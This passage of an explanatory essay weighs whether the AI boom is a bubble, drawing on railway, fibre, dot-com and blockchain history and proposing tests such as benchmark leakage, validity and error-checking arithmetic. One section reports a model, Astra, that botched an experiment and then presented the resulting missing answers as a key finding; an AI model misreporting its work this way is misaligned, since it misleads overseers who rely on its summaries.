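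Wang and Chen designed the study but did not run its tests on market data. They instead judged each part of the industry from published evidence. Chip makers had the strongest case for high prices, because they had large sales and profits. Bubbles were most likely among private AI developers, applications that repackage another company's model, and data centres built on speculation. They concluded that AI was a real technological revolution with "localized bubble dynamics".

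This conclusion is sensible, but it is so broad that almost any outcome would fit it. Nvidia's fall in November seems to contradict the favourable judgment on chip makers, but the company's legal and management problems caused some of that fall. Wang and Chen had also warned that customers may order twice as many chips as they need during a shortage, and that a few buyers account for most of the demand. They add that a bubble can deflate without a crash if earnings catch up with prices, as they would if Anthropic's sales grew fivefold while its share price stayed the same.

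### Railways, fibre and the dot-com crash

Three earlier booms ended in crashes even though the technology worked. British investors poured money into railway companies in the 1840s. Railway shares lost well over half their value from 1845 to 1850, while the network grew from about 2,400 miles to more than 6,000. The trains ran as promised, but too many companies had built lines for the same passengers, and shareholders had paid prices that assumed every line would be full.

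In the late 1990s telecom companies laid far more fibre-optic cable than anyone needed. Four years after the crash, 85% to 95% of the fibre laid in the 1990s was still unused, according to Fortune (2025). Shares in Corning, the largest maker of fibre, fell from nearly $100 to about $1, and yearly revenue at the equipment maker Ciena dropped from $1.6 billion to $300 million. But the cables worked, and other companies bought them cheaply and later used them to carry video and other traffic that had hardly existed in the late 1990s.

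People also kept using the internet after the dot-com crash. American online retail sales rose from about $28 billion in 2000 to about $45 billion in 2002, while internet shares were collapsing. Some shareholders waited much longer than others to recover their losses. Amazon's shares took more than eight years to return to their price of March 1999, according to Advisor Perspectives (2025). Cisco's equipment ran much of the internet, but its shares lost 89% of their value and had to rise ninefold to recover, which took 25 years. Mackintosh opens *The Eerie Parallels Between AI Mania and the Dot-Com Bubble* with the same case.

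Fibre is the closest match to data centres, but one piece of evidence suggests that data centres are not yet overbuilt. Anthropic paid extra for computing power in the third quarter because it could not get enough through its long contracts, whereas nobody paid extra for fibre in 2001. This shortage could end quickly if the many data centres under construction open just as demand slows.

### What a crash could tell us about the models

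On Friday, November 20, a mathematician at Anthropic announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. Anthropic's shares fell 8% that day, as the Nasdaq 100 finished its worst week in more than six years. The falling market had no bearing on whether the proof was valid, nor did the proof establish that either $83 or $97 was the right price for a share.

One can put a rough number on how much a crash should change anyone's mind. Suppose you are 90% sure that the technology works, so the odds are 9 to 1. Booms often overshoot, so you think a crash has a 60% chance of happening even if it works, and a 90% chance if it doesn't. After a crash, the odds become

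9 × (0.6 / 0.9) = 6,

or 6 to 1, which is a probability of 86%. The crash has moved you by only four percentage points, because you expected one to be likely in either case. These percentages are invented, and someone who thinks that working technologies rarely crash should change their mind by more. The railways, fibre and the internet show that a crash can happen to a technology that works, but not how often it does, since people remember them because the technology survived. Business blockchain also fell out of favour with investors, and it did not have much to offer afterwards.

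The reasons for a crash matter more than its size. A crash would be evidence against the technology if customers cancelled because the models kept making mistakes they couldn't tolerate, but not if it came from higher interest rates, an investigation into Nvidia's accounts or competition from cheap models. Baker's main argument even depends on AI working, since cheap Chinese models could not take customers from OpenAI if they were no good.

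OpenAI's flat revenue is harder to interpret. Its customers may have decided the models were not worth the money, moved to Anthropic or Google, or paid less for the same work. If prices fell by 20% and revenue stayed the same, customers would be using 25% more (1 / 0.8 = 1.25). To find out what happened, one would need to know how much customers used the models and why some of them left.

### Chips wear out, and research costs money

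An AI crash would leave behind less usable infrastructure than the railway and fibre crashes did. Track lasts for decades, and unused fibre still worked when demand arrived. Companies usually expect to replace AI chips within about six years, because the chips wear out or because newer ones do the same work with much less electricity. Chips and other equipment make up around 80% of the cost of a data centre, according to Tully, so only about $2 billion of every $10 billion that investors lost would have bought buildings and power connections still usable in the 2040s. If demand arrived ten years late, as it did for some of the fibre, most of the AI equipment would be worn out or obsolete by then.

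A crash would leave trained models and chips behind. A trained model is a file, which doesn't wear out, and people have already downloaded many capable ones. Running a model takes far less computing than training it, and bankrupt companies would sell their chips cheaply, as crypto miners sold theirs to CoreWeave's founders in 2018. Translators and programmers could therefore keep using models at least as good as today's, even if half the industry closed.

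A crash would make it harder to fund better models. Marcus cites a report that one family of Claude models cost $10 billion to develop, and few investors would pay for that just after a crash. The largest companies could still afford it. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic alone raised $141 billion before its listing and had $131 billion left. Smaller developers could not afford it, and Sharma expects a crash to wipe out a large part of the roughly 70,000 AI start-ups. University research would probably suffer too, as it did after the expert systems boom.

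Progress could therefore slow after a crash for lack of money, and many people would take this as proof that the methods had reached their limit. To identify the cause, researchers would have to compare models trained with similar amounts of computing before and after the crash. If the later models were clearly better, the methods would still be improving, and the slowdown would be due to smaller budgets.

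## How can one tell a lasting capability from an overclaim?

A hospital that must decide this year whether to buy a transcription system has to use the evidence available now. A market crash would come too late to help and might reveal little about whether the system works. The hospital needs to know whether it is buying a lasting capability, which people will keep using for its results after the novelty and the investment boom have passed, or relying on an overclaim, a promise that goes further than the evidence. Seven tests can help, though all of them can mislead.

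### A claim specific enough to fail

McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, placed his own field on the border of "crackpottery", eight years before he described a possible AI winter. One of his complaints was that a researcher who calls the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND has assumed what he needs to show, and may fool many people, especially himself. He suggested calling the loop G0034 instead and seeing whether anyone still believed that it understood something.

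Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, revived the complaint in her 2021 paper *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think*, which *wishful mnemonics* (2023) quotes. She listed the use of such names as one of four fallacies that make people too optimistic about AI. The others are treating success at a narrow task as a first step towards general intelligence, expecting tasks that are easy for people to be easy for machines, and assuming that intelligence happens only in the brain. Tests have misleading names too. A program that beats people on the "General Language Understanding Evaluation" has done well on nine sets of language exercises, but it may still not understand language.

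McDermott's renaming trick still works. Many companies now build software from several AI "agents" with job titles, which suggests a staff of cooperating specialists. Pieraccini built a travel-booking system with one model and then with several agents, using the same amount of computing for each version, and the single model did just as well. In published systems, he found "agents" doing jobs such as checking whether a date falls within a range, which a few lines of ordinary code do faster and more accurately. If the seller called that agent "date comparison", few customers would pay extra for it. Pieraccini has not yet published the details, and travel booking is only one task, but any buyer would do well to ask, as he does, what each part does.

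He calls this the illusion of autonomy. He admires the technology, but he thinks this illusion and four others, those of science, knowledge, craft and the market, make it look more finished than it is.

The linguist Bender (2026) objects to the term "artificial intelligence". She argues that it lumps together separate, purpose-built systems for tasks such as folding proteins, playing chess, translating and answering questions, and so suggests a single flexible machine. Her argument is fair for protein folding, which specialised programs do, but it no longer holds for translation because general-purpose language models now do that well.

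A testable claim specifies the task, the conditions, the success rate and the date. The roboticist Rodney Brooks has done more than most forecasters to meet this standard. On January 1, 2018, he published a long list of predictions about self-driving cars, robots, AI and space travel (Brooks, 2018). For each event he gave a year by which it would happen, a year before which it would not, or "not in my lifetime". He has scored the list every January since. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026), the latest scoring, has sections on what he nearly got wrong and what he missed eight years ago.

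Brooks retired his prediction tables in mid-2026. *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026) explains that few dated events were left and that many things had gone in directions nobody expected in 2018. Any list of dated predictions has this limit, because a forecaster can only put dates on events he has thought of.

Dates also don't help much if the event is vague. Brooks predicted in 2018 that the "next big thing" in AI after deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and he later counted large language models as a success. But large language models are a form of deep learning, so a stricter judge could have marked the prediction wrong. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026* (Brooks, 2026), he predicts that only Waymo and Zoox will determine whether self-driving cars succeed in the United States, and that the key measure will be how often a person has to intervene.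 This prediction is more specific, but it needs a number for how rare interventions must be.

A claim can also be precise and true without mattering to the buyer. The speech recognition system Harpy met its published targets in 1976, but people could not have used it to dictate a letter.

### A check by someone with no stake

Brooks scores his own predictions, and his work in robotics gives him a stake in some of the answers. Sellers have a bigger stake, and in an outside check someone else chooses the tasks and scores the results.

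The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports results from the Remote Labor Index, one of the better checks, which the centre developed with Scale Labs. The index consists of 240 real freelance projects, including architectural drawings, videos and web apps, worth $144,000 in total. Evaluators compare the AI's files with a paid professional's and count a project as automated only if the AI's work is at least as good.

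When the index first appeared, the best system automated 2.5% of the projects. Eight months later, in mid-2026, Anthropic's Fable 5 reached 16.1%, or about 39 of the 240, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Anthropic could accurately advertise a sixfold improvement, even though five out of six projects would still have been unacceptable to a client.

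Impartial testers can still choose unusual tasks. Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us* points out that the index includes only projects that a person can judge by looking at the results, so it leans towards multimedia work and an accountant would learn little from it. Impartial judges can also know too little. The crowd workers who rated Microsoft's Chinese translations in 2018 had nothing to gain from the result, but professional translators disagreed with them when they saw whole articles.

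### Success outside the test

A model can do well on a test because the questions were in its training data. This is called leakage, or contamination. It happens because engineers collect training data from the internet, where public tests and their answers get copied. Removing exact copies of the questions isn't enough, because a translated question or a discussion of the answer can give away just as much.

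One way to detect leakage is to write a new test of the same difficulty and compare the scores. In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI wrote about 1,200 new problems in the style of GSM8k, a popular set of school arithmetic problems. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, while the best models of the time scored almost the same on both sets. Leakage had therefore inflated some scores, but it didn't explain the general improvement in arithmetic.

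It is hard to make the new test as difficult as the old one. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that researchers at Epoch AI tested models on Slay the Spire, a strategy video game. The game is nearly ten years old, so the training data must contain plenty of advice about it. GPT-6 Astra won 98% of its games at the basic difficulty and 17% at the hardest. To find out how much the model relied on prior knowledge, the researchers also tested it on the sequel, which came out in 2026, and it won 35% of its games at the hardest difficulty.

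The sequel's hardest setting is easier than the original's, so Astra's higher win rate there doesn't mean it plays the unfamiliar game twice as well. Top human players win an estimated 85% of games in the original and 95% in the sequel. By these estimates, Astra won about 20% as often as they did in the original and 37% as often in the sequel. The correction is rough, but it gives no sign that Astra's skill came mainly from memorised advice.

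Another approach is to use material that was never public. The tasks in Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) come from private code that the company licensed from other firms, and involve work such as fixing billing and calculating taxes. The best system, Fable 5.1 running in Claude Code, solved 38.8%. But there were only ten tasks, and each system made 80 attempts in all. If a system tried every task equally often, one unusually easy or hard task could move its score by up to ten points.

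A system's failure on tasks outside its test matters only if the buyer will use it for those tasks. XCON was useful only for configuring DEC's computers, and DEC kept it for years.

### What a benchmark score measures

A benchmark can be free of leaks and still not measure what its name suggests, which researchers call a problem of validity. For example, Latent Space reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest version of FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles. But the model fell short when Epoch AI gave it work that Epoch's own staff do.

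*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a trial of six models on 11 tasks. The models had to design graphics, write short research reports, build interactive data tools, investigate data centres and plan experiments. Each received roughly what a new employee would get, including a workspace and a Google account, and had one attempt at each task with no human help. Epoch graded the work against the requirements it sets for employees. Astra and Fable 5.1 did best, meeting 65% of the requirements on average.

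That doesn't mean the models could do 65% of the job, because they may have met the easier requirements and missed the harder ones. Epoch would have rejected or sent back every one of these pieces if an employee had submitted it. In one experiment, Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models it was testing, which would have misled a manager who read only the summary.

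Hong and colleagues give three reasons why benchmarks look better than this. Many compare new models with old ones instead of with people, most include only tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train a model for a particular test. Such training produces high scores even without leaked questions, much as drilling pupils for an exam can.

Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models in November. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two were roughly tied on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models did reach the level Epoch expects of a contractor when analysing a data centre.

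The trial has its own bias, though, toward tasks the models fail. Epoch had removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try, and staff now partly automate that step. If testers drop each task once a model masters it, the models will fail everything that remains, however much they improve. The trial is good evidence that these models could not replace Epoch's researchers in late 2026, but a poor measure of how much of Epoch's work they could take over.

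A model's score can be very high or very low depending on which tasks are chosen. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) chose fields where they expect advanced AI to be most valuable, such as chip design and trading, and the best model scored 12%. Neither that figure nor Astra's 99.9% measures how good AI is in general.

Some tests also contain mistakes. *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* is about one of the most respected benchmarks. Mantell and Stewart report that, of eight other benchmarks Epoch reviewed, one passed, three were flawed, and four came with too little information to judge. Errors usually make a model look less capable than it is, because its correct answers lose points wherever the answer key is wrong. They can also help show that a model has seen the key. If a tenth of the key is wrong, a model that solves every problem correctly by itself scores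 about 90%, so a score of 97% suggests that the answers leaked.

### Errors that are cheap to catch

A tool that makes mistakes can still be useful, depending on what the mistakes cost and how easily the user can find them. Suppose a tool saves 30 minutes on a task when its answer is right. Checking the answer takes 5 minutes, and a mistake that nobody catches costs 120 minutes later. When the user does catch a mistake, they do the task by hand and lose the 30 minutes they would have saved. The average gain per task, in minutes, is then

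G = 30 − 5 − e · [(1 − m) · 30 + m · 120],

where e is the share of answers that are wrong and m is the share of wrong answers that the check misses. Without any checking, the gain is 30 − 120e.

| | Tool wrong 10% of the time | Tool wrong 25% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Check catches every mistake | 22 minutes gained | 17.5 minutes gained |
| Check catches half | 17.5 gained | 6.25 gained |
| Check catches none | 13 gained | 5 lost |
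| No check | 18 gained | 0 |

A careful user of the worse tool saves 17.5 minutes, compared with 13 for a careless user of the better one. At an error rate of 10%, even a check that catches half the mistakes takes slightly more time than it saves. If a five-minute check caught every mistake, the user would save time as long as the tool was wrong less than 83% of the time.

This is why mathematics suited AI so well. OpenAI's model made progress on only 9% of the problems it was given in October 2026. That rate would be far too low for tax advice, but when a program like Lean checks the proofs, failed attempts use some computing without wasting anyone's time.

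The calculation depends on how well it estimates the damage from mistakes, and an average can hide rare but severe ones. If one answer in a thousand leads to a mistake that takes 500 hours to fix, that alone adds an average of 30 minutes to every task and cancels the time saved. The harm may also fall on someone else, as when a clinic saves time on its notes but the patient suffers because they name the wrong drug.

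People also tend to check less carefully once a tool has been right for weeks, so m can rise while e falls. Having the model check its own work is a weak substitute for human checking, since Hong found that models preferred their own output to better human work. Pieraccini suggests using a checker that has not seen how the first model reached its answer, because it is less likely to repeat the first model's mistake. Jarred Sumner used copies of Claude as reviewers in this way when he moved Bun to Rust.

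### Repeated use at a price that covers the cost

Subscription renewals are better evidence of a lasting capability than first purchases, which may only show that the advertising was good. A customer who renews has usually tried the product on their own work and data for longer than any benchmark lasts. Renewals are weaker evidence when the price is below cost, because investors are then paying for part of the use. People used Alexa for years, for example, while Amazon lost money on the devices.

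By this standard, the evidence for generative AI improved in 2026. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) puts Anthropic's third-quarter spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion, against revenue of $17.0 billion. Some of that computing went into developing new models, so customers together paid well over the cost of running the models they used. Anthropic still made a small operating loss after its other expenses, and OpenAI made a much larger one.

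A capability can be real even when few people use it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that a new method changes the economy only after engineers turn it into products, people learn to use them, and organisations rearrange their work. The later stages depend on habits, rules and who is responsible for mistakes, which change slowly however good the models get. A hospital that hasn't bought a system may be waiting for its insurer, so the delay isn't evidence that the system fails.

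Narayanan (2026) defended this view in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July keynote to machine learning researchers. He argued that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. His framework applies unless something breaks the pattern, such as AI systems that keep improving themselves. That exception is reasonable, but it makes the framework harder to refute. The argument also describes companies better than individuals, more than a billion of whom started using ChatGPT within four years.

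### Falling cost for the same quality

An expensive demonstration can become an everyday tool if the cost of the same result keeps falling. A seller can also lower the price by making the product worse, so one has to compare prices at a fixed quality. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, written for Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) did this by finding the cheapest way at different dates to reach a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games.

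In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of PhD-level science, for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for four hundredths of a cent a question, about 725 times less. Across all the benchmarks, the cost of a given score fell by about 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold in a year. The decline is fastest just after a model first reaches a score, at 66% a quarter, and slows to 32% two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies charge a premium until competitors catch up.

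How fast costs fall depends on the tests and the method. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that they fall by a factor of five to ten each year. It also cites earlier work in which the cost of solving problems fell by a factor of 24.5 a year on one mathematics test and 3.2 on another. Even at the slowest of these rates, a $100 cost would fall to about $3 in three years.

Nils Lehr, an economist commenting on the post, objected that AI companies sell at a loss, so subsidies may explain part of the fall in price. He is right that prices can differ from costs, but a subsidy could explain only a small part of a change this large. If OpenAI charged the full cost in 2025 and a tenth of the cost in 2026, its cost would still have fallen more than 70-fold.

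Another reader made the better objection that the price of a benchmark score differs from the price of finished work. Suppose a task needs $1 of computing and $10 of a person's time for checking. If computing becomes 13 times cheaper, the total falls from $11 to about $10.08, or by 8%. The customer would hardly notice the change, even though Epoch's chart would show a large drop. Cheaper computing helps more if the user can use it for extra attempts and automatic checks that reduce the person's work.

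### Survival when investment shrinks

Investors fund free trials, discounts and sales staff, which attract users who might not come otherwise. When the funding ends, the remaining users are mostly those who want the product for what it does.

Dictation software passed a severe version of this test. The Belgian company Lernout & Hauspie bought Dragon Systems, the maker of the dictation program NaturallySpeaking, in 2000 and collapsed soon afterwards in an accounting scandal. ScanSoft bought the speech technology out of the bankruptcy and kept selling NaturallySpeaking, because doctors, lawyers and people who could not type still wanted it. ScanSoft later renamed itself Nuance, and Microsoft completed its purchase of the company for almost $20 billion in 2022.

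Products can also disappear for reasons unrelated to whether they work. Lisp machines worked as advertised, but cheaper computers replaced them. Other products stay in use after they stop being useful because replacing them would be too much trouble. Many companies still run unpopular programs for this reason.

The main drawback is that one has to wait for a slump. A buyer can get part of the answer earlier by asking what would happen if the price rose to cover the seller's full cost. The tool in the worked example saves 22 minutes a task when it is wrong 10% of the time and the user catches every mistake. For someone whose time costs $60 an hour, that is worth $22. If the seller raised the charge from $1 to $2 a task, the tool would clearly still be worth keeping. The tool that loses five minutes a task would not be worth using even if it were free.

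### The tests in 1985, 1997, 2018 and 2026

The best way to judge the tests is to try them on products whose success or failure is already known, using only what an informed buyer could have found out at the time. Three of the four cases in this table have had years to develop.

| Test | Expert systems, 1985 | Dictation software, 1997 | Business blockchain, 2018 | AI programming tools, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
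| Specific claim | Yes for XCON, rarely for the field | Yes | Rarely | Yes, for many jobs |
| Outside check | Little | Yes, any buyer could try it | Little | Yes, with mixed results |
| Success elsewhere | No, each subject needed new rules | Weak with noise or several speakers | Few systems left the pilot stage | Partly, 38.8% on private code |
| Errors cheap to catch | Often, since parts had to fit together | Yes, the speaker saw the text | No, false entries looked like true ones | Often, if the project has good tests |
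| Paid use that covers cost | Yes at DEC, unproven elsewhere | Too early to tell | No | Much paid use, but some sellers lose money |
| Falling cost | For computers, not for specialists | Yes | No advantage over a database | Yes, very fast |
| Survival in a slump | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| What happened | XCON lasted, but most buyers gave up | It lasted in a few professions, then speech recognition spread in a new form | Companies dropped most projects | Not yet known |

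A buyer should run the tests on an ordinary customer of about their own size, since the example a seller showcases is the one most likely to pass. XCON did well on several of the tests, but most other companies could not make such a system worth its cost, so a buyer who judged expert systems by XCON in 1985 would have made an expensive mistake.

The tests assess what a system can do now, and they can misjudge where the technology will lead. A buyer who applied them to dictation software in 1997 would have concluded that it suited one person in a quiet room, which was true for the next decade. But the buyer could not have predicted from the table that a different method would put speech recognition on nearly every phone. In 1985 neural networks would have failed all seven tests because they did almost nothing that anyone would buy, and a research agency that relied on the tests would have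 cut off the work that led to today's models.

The tests worked most clearly on business blockchain, which did badly on every one available in 2018. But someone who applied the same verdict to all of crypto would also have dismissed stablecoins, most of whose practical uses came later.

AI programming tools have the best record of the four, but their column would have looked different at an earlier date. In mid-2025 the most careful outside check was METR's trial, in which experienced developers took 19% longer with AI. A company that permanently rejected the tools because of that result would have missed the far more capable ones of 2026. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose more than sixfold in eight months, so an assessment of a generative model goes out of date much sooner than one of a database. Maintenance costs caused most expert systems to fail, and the table can't show how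 much it will cost in five years to maintain the code that AI writes today.

Counting how many tests a technology passes would be a mistake, because the tests overlap and differ in importance. Falling costs make it easier to charge a price that covers them, so passing both the cost and price tests rarely counts as two separate pieces of evidence. A single failure can also be decisive. A medical system whose mistakes nobody can detect in time is dangerous even if it is cheap, popular and profitable.

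### The problem of hindsight

It is easy to find tests that fit the past. A useless test that passes or fails each product by coin toss has a one in eight chance of sorting three past cases correctly. Among seven such tests, the chance that at least one gets all three right is 1 − (7/8)⁷, or 61%. A good record on expert systems, dictation and blockchain is therefore weak evidence that any one of these tests works. The independent reason for each test is stronger evidence. For example, the arithmetic of checking errors would hold even if none of the three products had existed.

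Knowing the outcome also affects how one fills in the table. Rising costs look like an obvious warning once one knows that DEC had 59 maintenance staff, but that count is from 1989. In 1985 an optimist could reasonably have replied that better tools would soon make rules cheaper to maintain. Someone who believed that expert systems had succeeded in business would probably find the same evidence for 1985 encouraging.

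The three old cases are also famous because they make good stories. A fairer trial would include every product that a trade magazine reviewed in a given year, ask judges to apply the tests using only documents from that year, and compare their verdicts with what was still on sale a decade later. The judges would still recognise some of the names, which could influence their verdicts.

Brooks's method avoids this problem because he wrote his predictions down before he knew the answers. A company can do the same with its AI subscriptions. For each subscription, it would record the task, the current error rate, the minutes saved after checking, the highest price it would pay, and whether it expects to still be using the tool in three years. Someone other than the person who bought the tool should do the scoring.
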